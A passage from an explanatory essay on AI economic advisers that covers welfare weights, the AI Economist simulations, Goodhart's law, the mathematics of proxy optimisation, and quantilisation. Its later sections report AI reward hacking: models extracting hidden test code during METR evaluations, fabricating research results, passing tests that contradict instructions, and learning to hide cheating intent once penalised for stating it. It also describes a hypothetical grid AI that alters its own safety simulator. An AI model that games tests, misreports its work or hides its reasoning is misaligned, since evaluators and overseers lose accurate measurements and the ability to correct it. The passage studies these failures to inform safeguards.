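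The officials who see these calculations don't share one λ. *How Monetary Policy Is Made* (Howes, Dordal and colleagues, 2025) studied transcripts of past Fed meetings and found that officials with the same staff forecasts often wanted different interest rates. Differences in how they saw the trade-off between inflation and output were especially important. In the end, the committee largely followed the chair. The λ behind US policy may therefore be close to the chair's, and it can change when a new one takes over.

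Vagueness lets committee members who could never agree on a number still agree on an interest rate, and it spares central bankers the criticism they would face if they announced how many jobs they would trade for a point less inflation. An AI adviser that minimises a loss function can't be vague in this way, and a default λ chosen by its developers would get less public scrutiny than a governor's letter.

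### Adding up people

The loss function uses national totals, so it gives the same score whether unemployment is spread evenly across the country or concentrated in one town. A social welfare function, a formula that combines the situation of everyone in a society into one score, can account for who gains and who loses.

Imagine a society of two people. Under one policy their incomes are 10 and 90, and under another they are both 40.

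| Formula | 10 and 90 | 40 and 40 | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of incomes | 100 | 80 | The first |
| Sum of logarithms | 6.8 | 7.4 | The second |
| Income of the worst-off person | 10 | 40 | The second |

The sum counts an extra unit of income equally, whoever gets it. With logarithms, a 10% rise counts the same for everyone, so an extra unit counts about nine times as much for the person with 10 as for the person with 90. The third formula counts only the income of the poorest person. Economists associate it with the philosopher John Rawls, although he applied the idea to a society's basic institutions, not to individual policies.

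All three rules belong to one family and differ only in η, the number from the discount-rate formula that expresses how quickly extra income loses value as people get richer. Summing incomes corresponds to an η of 0, summing their logarithms corresponds to an η of 1, and the worst-off rule is the limit as η goes to infinity. In this example, the two policies tie when η is 0.5. Stern used an η of 1 and Nordhaus used 2, so both would have chosen equal incomes.

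The government could choose the first policy and then transfer 40 from the richer person to the poorer one. If the transfer had no effect on how much people worked, both would have 50, which is better than 40 each on every formula. But the person earning 90 may work less if a tax takes almost half of it, which would leave less to share. How much to tax depends on both the chosen formula and how people respond.

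Mark Carney, then governor of the Bank of England, discussed the Bank's trade-offs in *Lambda* (2017), a speech at the London School of Economics. He began by asking whether people with different preferences can reach coherent judgements about society at all, a question the economist Amartya Sen had worked on. Combining people's values is a different problem from the one researchers have mostly given AI, which is to calculate the best policy for a formula somebody has already chosen.

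### The AI Economist

The AI Economist, the tax project that Socher helped create, was the best-known early attempt. A team at the software company Salesforce released a first version in 2020, and Zheng, Trott and colleagues reported the full experiments in *The AI Economist* (2022).

Gather-Trade-Build is a simulated world in which four or ten workers move around a grid, collect wood and stone, trade them for coins and build houses. Each house uses one unit of wood and one of stone and earns the builder between 10 and 30 coins, depending on their skill. Every action takes effort. A run lasts ten tax years of 100 steps each. At the start of each year, a planner sets the tax rate for each of seven income brackets, and at the end it shares the revenue equally among the workers. The planner can see incomes and trades but not skills, so it can't tax skill directly.

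The workers and the planner both use reinforcement learning. Each worker tries to get more coins for less effort, and the planner tries to raise a measure of social welfare. Training them together is unstable because the workers must adapt whenever taxes change, and the planner must then adjust taxes to their new behaviour. Workers who faced high taxes too early could learn that work is never worth the effort and stop working. Zheng and colleagues therefore first trained the workers without taxes or a penalty for effort, introduced each gradually, and exposed the workers to random tax rates before the planner began to learn.

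They tried two objectives. The first, which they called utilitarian, was a weighted sum of the workers' utilities, meaning the value of their coins minus the effort they spent. They weighted each worker by the inverse of their income, so someone with a tenth of another worker's income counted ten times as much. Most utilitarians would count everyone equally.

The second objective was equality multiplied by productivity. Productivity is total income, and equality is 1 when everyone has the same income and 0 when one person has everything. With two people, the product always equals twice the income of the poorer one, so it gives the same ranking as the worst-off rule. With four people, an extra coin adds 2 to the score if it goes to the poorest, about 1.33 if it goes to the next poorest, 0.67 for the third and nothing for the richest, as long as their order stays the same. A politician could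 easily endorse "equality times productivity" as an even compromise without realising that it gives no credit for an extra coin that the richest person keeps. The product also leaves out the effort people spend earning their income.

Zheng and colleagues compared the planner with a free market with no taxes, a version of the 2018 US federal income tax, and a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. The formula calculates the best tax rates from the distribution of incomes and how strongly incomes respond to tax. In a much simpler economy, where the formula is known to be optimal, the planner learned nearly the same taxes, which is some evidence that the method works.

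In Gather-Trade-Build the planner did better than the Saez formula:

| | Four workers | Ten workers |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in the utilitarian objective | 8% | 2% |
| Gain in equality times productivity | 12% | 8.6% |

This was a demanding comparison because Zheng and colleagues gave the Saez formula whichever estimate of people's responses to taxes worked best. The planner also beat the other two systems in almost every case, although its lead over the US tax in one of the ten-worker worlds was not statistically significant. The Saez formula always beat the US tax on the utilitarian measure but often lost to it on equality times productivity.

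The planner did better partly because the workers affected each other. Skilled workers had learned to buy materials and build, and less skilled ones to gather and sell materials. When the tax on high incomes rose, the best builder bought less wood and stone, and the poorest workers earned less although they didn't pay the higher rate. The Saez formula leaves out this effect. In the world with four workers, the planner set its highest rates on middle incomes, with lower rates just below and above them. Zheng and colleagues could not give an intuitive explanation of the tax schedules it learned, which would make them hard to defend in a parliament.

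The workers also learned to avoid tax legally. If a schedule charges 50% on the first 100 coins of the year and 10% on the rest, someone who earns 100 coins in each of two years pays 100 in total. If they earn all 200 in one year and nothing in the other, they pay 60. High earners in the simulation learned to time their income this way without being told to. They didn't do it under the US schedule, because its rates rise with income and there is no benefit to earning more in one year and less in another. The planner lost some revenue to this but still collected more than any other system.

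Zheng and colleagues acknowledged that their simulated economy, Gather-Trade-Build, had few workers, all fully rational, and used no detailed real data. They said the results were "not ready to be implemented as real-world policy" and warned that somebody could use a future version to increase inequality and avoid responsibility by citing the AI's recommendation. The simulation is also limited for a government that wants full employment, because nobody in it has an employer. Workers can choose to be idle, but they can't look for a job and fail to find one.

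Later projects made the simulated people more realistic. In 2025, Seth Karten and colleagues used language models as both the workers and the planner, and other groups have built larger simulations with households, firms and banks. No government has announced that it sets taxes this way.

### What one adviser did with three objectives

*Economic World Model*, released in November by Mi, Ming and colleagues (2026), combines the two approaches by giving a language model a simulated economy in which to test its proposals. A neural network trained on US survey records from 2014 to 2018 predicts how each simulated household's spending and working hours change with its circumstances. Standard economic equations then calculate how those decisions affect firms, banks, government debt and the next year's economy. The researchers tuned these equations to match US data from 2015 to 2019.

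They tested the system on later years. Its predicted distribution of household spending for 2020 to 2024 overlapped with the actual distribution by 94.9%. Its one-year forecasts for 2024 were within 0.8% of the actual levels of output, consumption and productive capital. It was worse at predicting work. About 24% of people in the survey data worked no hours, but the model predicted only 7%. It also failed to predict the 2020 recession, though it had no information from which to predict a pandemic. It is harder to judge whether such a simulation is a good guide to untried policies than whether it fits the past.

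The adviser was a version of DeepSeek Flash, a Chinese language model. It proposed several policies, ran each one through the simulated economy and chose the one with the best result. Mi and colleagues compared its choices with those it made without the simulator. They averaged the results over five runs:

| Objective | What the adviser chose | Gain in the objective | Hours worked | GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
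| GDP | Lower and less progressive income taxes | 8.89% | +13.29% | +8.89% |
| Welfare | Higher and more progressive income taxes | 34.40% | −12.39% | −11.11% |
| Size of the pension fund | Contributions of 17.5% instead of 9.4% | 87.11% | −3.41% | −2.47% |

The adviser may have answered the question correctly with the second result, though a finance minister might call it a disaster because GDP fell by more than it did in any recent recession. In the household equations that Mi and colleagues describe, people benefit from consumption and dislike work, so an hour less work is a gain. Hours fell by 12.39%, which turns a 40-hour week into a 35-hour one, and output fell by slightly less. Higher and more progressive taxes presumably left poorer households with a larger share of what remained, and many people would vote for that combination.

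The 34.40% gain is less informative than it looks, however, because Mi and colleagues give no formula for aggregate welfare, and a welfare score usually has no natural zero. A rise from 10 to 13.44 is a gain of 34.4%. Adding 90 to every score makes it a rise from 100 to 103.44, or 3.4%, without changing which policy is best. The figures therefore show that the adviser found a policy with a better score, but not that the benefit was three times as large as the loss of GDP.

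In the pension case, the adviser also pursued the goal it was given, but the goal was a worse one. Mi and colleagues used the size of the fund as a proxy for whether the pension system was sustainable. The easiest way to make a fund larger is to collect more money, and the adviser did that. Someone who asks for a sustainable pension system probably wants it to be able to pay what it has promised, and wouldn't care about further growth once it could. The objective rewarded growth beyond that point and didn't count the reduction in current workers' take-home pay.

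A practical way to tell these cases apart is to show the whole result to whoever set the objective and ask if they still want it. Someone who chose welfare knowing that it included leisure might well say yes, while someone who chose the pension fund would probably rewrite the instruction.

Combining several goals into one score doesn't necessarily prevent this. *The Human Utility Factor* (Kandasamy, 2026) multiplies measures of people's agency, wellbeing and economic stability, so that a very low value on any of them would pull down the total. Learning agents in the paper's simulation still scored well with a lot of automation and little redistribution, contrary to Kandasamy's intention. This is one small simulation by an independent researcher, but the arithmetic is simple. Doubling one factor in a product makes up for halving another, so multiplication sets an exchange rate between goals,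 just as λ does. Kandasamy's remedy is a separate minimum for redistribution, which a high score elsewhere can't offset.

None of the three objectives was full employment, and the simulation was badly suited to testing it. Simulated wages adjust until employers want exactly as many hours as households offer, so everyone who wants to work at the going wage can. In that sense, the simulated economy always has full employment, even after hours fall by 12%. An adviser trained there could learn how to get people to work more, but not how to help someone who can't find a job.

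### Menus without a ranking

One reply is that the adviser should never choose the weights. It could work out what is possible and present the options to ministers for a decision, or let the public vote, as O'Neill and colleagues propose.

A simple model shows what such a menu might look like. Suppose an oil shock adds two points to inflation when expected inflation is 2% and u\* is 4%, and each extra point of unemployment reduces inflation by half a point. The central bank can then choose from these outcomes, among others:

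| Unemployment | Inflation | Best choice if λ is |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 2% | 0 |
| 6% | 3% | 0.25 |
| 4.8% | 3.6% | 1 |
| 4% | 4% | Extremely large |

Ministers don't need to see the last column. They may find it much easier to choose between 6% and 4.8% unemployment than to name a value for λ. The adviser helps by leaving out plans that are worse than another plan on both goals. It could also tell ministers when a choice is inconsistent with one they made last year.

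But the menu can influence the choice even if every number in it is right. In 1992, Itamar Simonson and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between a camera at about $170 and one at about $240, and the choices split evenly. When the researchers added a third camera at about $470, 57% chose the $240 one and only 22% chose the cheapest. Officials may have more practice at resisting a middle option, but they face the same temptation. The middle option has 6% unemployment if the adviser shows only the first three rows of the table, and 4.8% if it shows only the last three. Choosing which rows to show could therefore determine whether more than a million Americans have work.

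Adding goals also reduces the number of plans the adviser can safely drop, because it can safely drop a plan only if another is at least as good on every goal. If two plans are equally likely to be better on any given measure, and the measures are unrelated, one plan beats the other on both of two measures half the time. One would beat the other on all 31 indicators of the UN expert group's dashboard about once in a billion comparisons. Real indicators tend to move together, which makes this less rare, but almost every plan would still remain. Ministers can't read thousands of plans, so the adviser would need some way to shorten the list, and any way of doing that favours some goals over others.

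The menu's headings also contain weights. An unemployment rate counts someone out of work for a month the same as someone out of work for three years. Inflation figures weight prices by total spending, so rich households' purchases affect them more than poor households' purchases do. A column for natural wealth would depend on shadow prices, and therefore on a discount rate. Ministers can't correct for these choices unless they know about them.

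A better version would use a range of weights that the ministers have agreed on. Some philosophers, including Joseph Raz and Ruth Chang, deny that there is always a precise exchange rate between different kinds of good. A minister may be unable to rank policy A against policy B, and still be unable to if unemployment under A falls from 6% to 5.9%. If the two policies had been exactly equal, that improvement should have made A the better choice. If the minister's priorities fit any λ from 0.8 to 1.5, for example, the adviser should recommend a policy only if it is best across that whole range, and otherwise hand the decision back.

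After the oil shock, a λ of 0.8 leads to unemployment of about 5.0%, and a λ of 1.5 to about 4.6%. Ministers who disagree by a factor of almost two about the value of a job would therefore choose policies whose unemployment rates differ by only about 0.4 percentage points. For a choice between two fixed policies, the adviser could report the λ at which its recommendation changes, as Alan Taylor did. An opposition party could ask the same adviser for a menu based on the party's own range of weights and headings, and voters could compare the two menus.

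## What happens when a proxy is maximised

Ministers could agree on every weight and still get bad advice, because an adviser applies the weights to published figures. The unemployment rate is a useful proxy because it has usually fallen when more people found work they wanted. But an adviser that spends years pushing the rate down will look for every way to lower it, including ways that don't involve finding people work.

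### Goodhart's law

Charles Goodhart came across this problem in the early 1970s as an economist at the Bank of England. He and others had found a fairly stable relation in British data between the amount of money people held, their incomes and interest rates. If that relation lasted, the Bank could slow the growth of money by raising interest rates. In 1971 the authorities abolished their limits on bank lending and relied on interest rates instead. Banks then competed for deposits by paying more for them. When interest rates rose, deposits paid more too, so people had less reason to move their money elsewhere. The broad money supply grew by about a quarter in 1972 and again in 1973. Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, called the experience "troublesome and at times unhappy".

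That text is a reprint of a paper he gave in Sydney in 1975, where he made the remark now known as Goodhart's law: "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it for control purposes. The oil shock and a property crash would have upset many economic relations anyway, but in a later account, which a blog reposted as *goodharts law* (2018), Goodhart recalls that the breakdowns seemed worst for the measures the authorities had chosen as targets. Radix UK's *Big data* reports him saying that he is better known for this throwaway line than for hundreds of more serious articles.

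The best-known wording of Goodhart's law, the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's, is too strong in claiming that when a measure becomes a target it ceases to be a good measure. Many central banks have targeted consumer price inflation since the 1990s, and the price indices still track what households pay reasonably well. Independent statisticians compile the index, so a central bank that wants to lower it has to influence actual prices. A government therefore needs to know which proxies will remain good measures when they become targets.

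### Four ways to lower the figure

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which a proxy can diverge from the goal it stands for. In any of these ways, an adviser could cut measured unemployment without helping the people the government meant to help.

In the regressional variant, choosing the option with the best score also selects for the difference between the score and the goal. Suppose an adviser ranks 100 employment schemes by how much each one lowers unemployment. Some schemes create full-time jobs and others create jobs of one hour a week, but both kinds of job count equally. The top-ranked scheme probably created an unusual number of one-hour jobs, even if nobody designed it to. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact measure.

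In the extremal variant, the proxy reaches values at which its usual relation to the goal no longer holds. When unemployment falls from 6% to 5%, people are usually doing more useful work. An adviser aiming for 0% could ban excavators, so that every trench needed fifty people with shovels. Countries that had low unemployment in the past kept their machines, so their experience is a poor guide to what would follow. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI agents, describes this variant as harder to anticipate than the regressional one, because the system's behaviour may change sharply with little or no warning.

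In the causal variant, whoever is in charge changes the proxy without advancing the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who raises pupils' grades without teaching them anything. An adviser could recommend counting everyone on a training course as employed. If 200,000 unemployed people are on courses, recorded unemployment falls by 200,000 on the day the rule changes.

The adversarial variant involves other people with goals of their own. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) recounts that the French authorities in colonial Hanoi paid a bounty for rats' tails, and rat catchers cut off the tails and released the rats to breed. An adviser might similarly recommend paying private agencies £1,000 for each person who stops being unemployed. Finding someone a job can take months, but an agency could earn the fee faster by making its appointments so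 unpleasant that people gave up looking for work and left the labour force.

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a forum post, objects that "adversarial" is too broad a category and that the regressional variant doesn't seem to be what the original law was about. The second point is fair, since Goodhart's own case involved banks and depositors who changed their behaviour. The distinctions are still useful because the variants need different remedies. A larger survey reduces random error but does not help if ministers change who counts as unemployed.

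### The arithmetic of selection

A simple model shows how much value is lost when an adviser maximises an imperfect proxy. Each policy has a true value V, but the adviser sees only P = V + E, where E is an error. V and E are independent, and each follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1. The adviser chooses the policy with the highest P.

The variance of P is 1 + 1 = 2, so its standard deviation is about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, which gives the winning policy a score of 2.51 × 1.41 ≈ 3.5. Value and error contribute equally to the spread of scores, so on average half of a high score is error:

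expected V, given P = P × 1/(1 + 1) = P/2

The winner's true value is therefore only about 1.8.

| Policies compared | Winner's score | Winner's true value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 |

The minister expects a value of 3.5 and gets 1.8, which is disappointing but still better than the average of 0 from choosing a policy at random. Even with a perfect measure, the best of 100 policies would have a value of 2.5. Searching through more policies continues to improve the result, although it also widens the gap between the expected and actual value. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* claims that optimising for a measure, however weakly, makes failure to hit the intended target more likely. In this model, that is true only in the sense that the minister gets less than expected.

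*Embedded Agency* suggests that correcting for the error is fairly easy with Bayes' rule, which here means halving every score. This changes the forecast, but it can change the choice only if some policies are harder to judge than others, so that their errors have different variances. Suppose a well-tested wage subsidy scores 2 with an error variance of 0.25, and an untried combination of taxes and spending scores 3 with an error variance of 4. Their expected values are 2 × 1/1.25 = 1.6 and 3 × 1/5 = 0.6, so a careful adviser would recommend the subsidy. Untried policies are supposed to justify having an adviser, but their scores need the largest discount.

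The model is also optimistic because it assumes normally distributed errors, which are almost never very large. Suppose instead that one policy in a thousand benefits from a flaw in the figures that adds 10 points to its score, whatever its true value. Among 100 policies, there is about a 10% chance that at least one benefits from the flaw, and the winner's average value falls slightly, to 1.6. Among 10,000, about ten will benefit, and one of them is almost certain to win. The winner's average value is then only 1.1, so the adviser does better choosing from 100 policies than from 10,000.

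*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the result of maximising a proxy depends on how likely extreme errors are. It distinguishes a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which pushing the proxy further is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. A government can't easily tell which form it faces, because policies with extreme errors are rare and may not appear in past data.

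### When a proxy is safe to maximise

Even a proxy that measures some things perfectly may leave out others, such as free time or safety at work. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study what happens when the omitted goods compete with the measured ones for the same resources.

Their worked example is a system that recommends content online, but the same formula works for an economy. Suppose people care equally about jobs, output, free time and safety. Total value is the sum of the four, and limited resources mean that the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. An adviser must maximise jobs plus output, because those are the figures the government publishes.

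| | Start | Midway | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs and output, each | 1 | 5 | 7.1 |
| Free time and safety, each | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Adviser's score | 2 | 10 | 14.1 |
| Total value | 16 | 20 | 14.1 |

At first the adviser does a lot of good, because the country had too few jobs, and a government judging it by those first few years would be impressed. After the midpoint, every gain in its score is worth less than the free time and safety people lose for it, and they end up worse off than when they started.

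In this example the damage stops when free time and safety reach zero, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss can grow without limit if some good left out of the objective can fall far enough. Their theorem also requires the goods to share limited resources, so that increasing one indefinitely means reducing another indefinitely. That exchange must eventually stop being worthwhile, as happens when each extra unit of a good is worth less or takes more resources to produce than the last. Finally, the system must keep pursuing the same incomplete objective until it reaches the maximum. Most economies meet the other conditions fairly well, but the government decides whether this last one is met.

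They also prove that two remedies work under further assumptions. The system could keep every omitted good at its present level, but somebody would have to know what they all were. Or people could revise the objective regularly, each time including the goods that matter most then. In the example, the government would add free time and safety before the midpoint. Regular revision works only if the system doesn't waste resources and doesn't change the world faster than people can respond. If the adviser's statistics were as late as some on the UN dashboard, it would have to act very slowly.

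Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, examine when a proxy is safe no matter how a system improves its score. They call a proxy "hackable" if it and the true goal rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. In their example, someone wants a robot to clean three rooms that matter equally. If the robot gets credit for only two of them, the proxy never conflicts with the owner's goal. If it gets credit for only the attic, it scores higher by cleaning the attic than by cleaning both of the other rooms, even though the owner would be better off with the two clean rooms. Leaving things out is safe, roughly, if everything omitted matters less in total than any single thing included, a condition few economic statistics would meet.

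Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all possible policies, including those that involve chance, no useful proxy passes unless it ranks every policy exactly as the true goal does. For example, three plans might have true values of 10, 6 and 0 and proxy scores of 10, 5 and 0, so both measures rank them in the same order. A risky plan with a 55% chance of turning out like the best plan and a 45% chance of turning out like the worst has an expected value of 5.5 on both measures. That is worse than the middle plan's true value of 6 but better than its proxy score of 5. Governments face choices like this all the time because every economic policy has uncertain results.

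The proof covers simplified environments with a finite number of situations. Its definition is also very strict, because one wrongly ranked pair of policies makes a proxy hackable, even if no system would ever come across that pair. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". They also show that if the list of policies is finite, there is always a useful proxy that can't be hacked, although the government would still have to find it.

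Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan use a more practical test in *Correlated Proxies* (2024). They count it as reward hacking when a system that optimises a proxy does worse on the true goal than a baseline policy, such as typical human driving for a self-driving car. For an economic adviser, the baseline would be what officials do now. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, optimising a proxy corrected with feedback does no worse on the true goal than the baseline. A proxy can be hackable in Skalse's sense and still lead to better policy than the finance ministry would have chosen without it.

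*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes how a capable AI can cause a catastrophe by pursuing a fixed objective that depends only on outcomes. The AI in the model knows how the world works and finds the policy that does best by that objective. A much less capable system is harmless in the model because it can't bring about anything extreme. In the paper's example, an AI manages software for a power grid and has to reduce the number of outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the AI loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator that would have revealed the danger.

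Their theorem gives a minimum for how much information about people's preferences the objective must contain if the result is to be safe:

information ≥ (1/a) × D

Here a is the largest chance that any particular outcome is achievable, and D grows as safe outcomes become rarer. In the simplest case, every outcome is either safe or unsafe. If one outcome in a thousand is safe, each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being achievable, and the designer wants at least a 50% chance of safety, then D is about 4 bits and the minimum is about 4 million bits.

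That is half a megabyte, far less than the text on which developers train a large language model, but it is only a minimum and the objective might need far more. Marklund and colleagues reach a figure too large to be practical because they treat an outcome as a whole course of future events. Describing a single safe course might take terabytes, and the objective would need to cover millions or billions of them in case most turned out impossible.

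The theorem assumes that knowing whether one outcome is good provides no information about any other. But someone who dislikes mass unemployment in Ohio will probably dislike it in Michigan too. Marklund and colleagues prove another version in which outcomes form groups of equal value, and argue that the number of groups to cover could still be enormous. Before anyone applies the result to a real adviser, the main question to settle is how much a system can learn about unfamiliar outcomes from familiar ones. Marklund and colleagues also leave open what happens if people keep updating the objective.

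An adviser that recommends a single interest rate between 0% and 10% can bring about few extreme outcomes, whatever its objective. The theorem is more relevant to a system that could redesign the whole economy.

### Governments that improved their figures

People have gamed economic statistics without AI. Unemployment in Britain passed three million in the early 1980s. In 1982 the government stopped counting people who had registered as looking for work and began counting people who claimed unemployment benefits, which took nearly 200,000 off the total. In 1983 it allowed most unemployed men over 60 to stop signing on, which removed about 160,000 more. Critics listed around thirty changes between 1979 and the mid-1990s, nearly all of which lowered the figure without finding anyone a job. Some had a reasonable administrative purpose, such as using benefit records that were cheaper to process.

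A larger change in recorded unemployment happened without a new definition. Christina Beatty and Steve Fothergill of Sheffield Hallam University studied Britain's coalfields, where recorded unemployment stayed surprisingly low even though pit closures had destroyed a huge number of jobs. Many of the men had moved onto sickness benefits, which usually paid more than unemployment benefits and didn't require them to look for work. Nationally, the number of people on these benefits more than tripled between the late 1970s and the mid-1990s, to about 2.5 million.

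Beatty and Fothergill estimated how many of these people were really unemployed by comparing each area with parts of southern England where jobs were plentiful, allowing for the poorer health of old industrial areas. In 2007 they put the number at about a million. They didn't accuse the claimants of fraud. Many had genuine health problems, but people with similar problems were working in places that had enough jobs. The figure is open to dispute because it depends on how much ill health the comparison allows for, but even half a million would have been a large addition to the official count.

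In 1998 the government adopted a household survey, based on the international definition of unemployment, as its main measure. Changes to the benefit rules no longer affected the figure, but it still excluded former miners on sickness benefit who had stopped looking for work.

Chinese local officials have been rewarded for meeting growth targets, and their governments also supply the data used to judge whether they have met them. The national statistics office knew that local figures were too high and had long adjusted them downwards. In 2019, Wei Chen, Xilu Chen, Chang-Tai Hsieh and Zheng Song found that these corrections were roughly right until about 2008, but that local exaggeration then increased and the corrections did not keep up. Using value-added tax records, which are harder to inflate, they estimated that official figures had overstated national growth by about 1.7 percentage points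 a year from 2008 to 2016. Over eight years, that would make the economy about 12% smaller than reported.

An AI adviser that learned from these figures would overestimate how well investment-led growth had worked, and it would wrongly rate the policies of provinces whose leaders exaggerated as the best.

### AI systems that game their tests

Skalse and colleagues wrote in 2022 that developers had usually managed to avoid reward hacking in practice. That claim has become harder to defend. METR (2026), which tests the abilities of AI systems, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested in the same way.

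METR gave the model over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. It then estimated the length of task that the model completes half the time. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it submitted intermediate work containing code that revealed what the hidden tests would check. The estimate of the model's ability depended on how METR scored these attempts:

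| Treatment of cheating | Estimated task length | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement. It usually counts cheating as failure, which puts the model within the normal range for recent systems. Someone who saw only the raw scores would have concluded that AI had improved enormously. A finance minister who sees only the unemployment rate could be misled in much the same way.

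OpenAI also admits in its documentation that the model has sometimes cheated on tasks and "fabricat[ed] research results", according to Research & Development World. This is worrying because an economic adviser's job would consist largely of research.

These were software tasks with tests that a program could exploit, and METR notes that how the instructions are worded may affect how often a model cheats. A study by Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini, first released in 2025, removes some of the uncertainty about what counts as cheating. They gave AI systems coding tasks in which the tests contradicted the written instructions, so a system could pass only by violating them. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time, passed 76% of the time in one version. Stricter instructions greatly reduced cheating in some settings, which suggests that it is worth taking ordinary care when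 writing a request.

### Wouldn't it know what full employment means?

In many stories about badly chosen goals, a machine takes its instructions literally. Socher imagines a company that asks an AI to maximise customer satisfaction scores at its call centre. The AI creates a million bots that call in and give the top rating, or gives customers $10,000 whenever an order goes wrong. A modern language model would infer that the company wanted neither. If a minister asks it for full employment, it can explain why banning excavators would not achieve what the minister wants.

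This objection works against the idea of a machine that takes every instruction literally, but a model can know what someone intends without having been trained to pursue it. In 2025 METR asked o3, an earlier OpenAI model, whether solutions in which it had cheated fitted the user's intentions, and it answered no in all ten trials. METR also counts the use of strategies that a task disallows as cheating, so ambiguous requests can't explain all of the behaviour it counts.

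Reinforcement learning can produce this gap even if nobody intends it. Suppose a developer trains an adviser in a simulated economy and scores each plan by the unemployment rate two years later. A plan that gets people into work lowers the rate by one point, and a plan that moves people on to sickness benefits lowers it by two. Training strengthens whatever led to the second plan. The adviser may understand that ministers would object, but the score doesn't depend on that understanding. A better understanding of the benefit system might even help it find such plans.

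Training can also reward a system for doing what people meant, as when developers ask human raters or other AI systems to judge whether an answer was honest and helpful. In the vending-machine business, one Claude model stopped deceiving people even though its objective was still to maximise its balance, which is somewhat encouraging. Understanding language therefore makes a better adviser possible, but whether a particular adviser uses that understanding in the government's interest depends on how its developers trained it.

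Human ratings are a proxy too. A rater sees a plan and a forecast, and if they can't tell which plan will work, they will prefer the one that sounds better. In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton tested a simplified version of this. They used a large model in place of a human judge and trained a smaller model to imitate its scores. They then trained language models to score well with the imitation. The judge's scores for these models rose at first, then fell as the imitation's scores kept rising.

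### Several measures and outside checks

One remedy is to use several indicators. If the adviser in the selection model averages four measures of a policy's value with independent errors, the variance of the average error falls to 0.25, and the top-scoring policy of 100 is worth 2.2 instead of 1.8, out of a possible 2.5. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, that policy is worth only 2.0. Unemployment figures and benefit claimant counts share many errors, so adding the counts to the unemployment figures would help less than adding tax records or a survey of household hardship.

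Adding indicators also makes the objective cover more of people's lives, which reduces the problem that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe, but the adviser can still sacrifice whatever the indicators omit. A government could therefore keep some measures out of the objective and use them only as checks. If unemployment falls by two percentage points while rent arrears and food bank visits rise, officials should investigate. The checks become less useful if officials repeatedly reject plans because of them, since the adviser may then learn to satisfy the checks too.

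Audits by outsiders are the better protection against changed definitions, but the auditors need their own data and secure jobs. In August 2025 President Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics after it published weak employment figures, which shows how vulnerable even a respected statistics office can be. Auditors of AI systems have even less protection. METR's agreement with OpenAI gave OpenAI the right to review METR's report and block conclusions that relied on confidential information. METR says it changed none of its conclusions, but warns the public not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight.

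Training a model on what an audit finds can make its misbehaviour harder to detect. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found that they could catch a model cheating by reading its written reasoning, where it often stated its plan openly. When they penalised it for such statements during training, it kept cheating but learned to hide its intention. METR is reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was fairly obvious, and would worry more if a future model showed much less of it, because that model might have learned to evade detection. Auditors of an economic adviser should therefore report to the people who decide whether to use it, and developers should be careful about training the system on what the auditors find.

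### Aiming for enough, or choosing by lot

Another approach is to stop maximising. The economist Herbert Simon called it "satisficing" to accept an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best. A government could ask for any plan expected to bring unemployment to 4.5% or less. The adviser would then have no reason to pursue 0% by banning excavators.

But a limit on how much the adviser has to achieve doesn't restrict how it achieves it. Moving 500,000 people on to sickness benefits might reach 4.5%, and so might a good training programme. If both do, the request gives no reason to prefer the programme. The adviser could also start maximising its certainty of reaching 4.5%. It would then have a strong reason to reclassify people, because that is far more reliable than anything that depends on employers.

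In 2016 Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed a more careful method called quantilisation. The system starts with a collection of ordinary options, such as plans that competent officials might have written. It ranks them by the proxy and chooses at random from the best tenth, or some other fraction. If it uses the best tenth, no option is more than ten times as likely to be chosen as it would be in a random draw from the whole collection. So if one plan in a thousand is dangerous, the chance of choosing a dangerous one is at most 1%, however high the dangerous plans score.

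The example of 10,000 policies shows the benefit of this. As before, ten of them exploit a flaw that adds 10 points to each one's score. Suppose these ten also do serious harm that the figures miss, so each has a true value of −20 but the same score as before.

| How the adviser chooses | Chance of a harmful policy | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| At random from all 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.0 |
| At random from the top half | 0.2% | 0.5 |
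| At random from the top 10% | 1% | 1.0 |
| At random from the top 1% | 10% | −0.3 |
| The highest score | Almost 100% | −20 |

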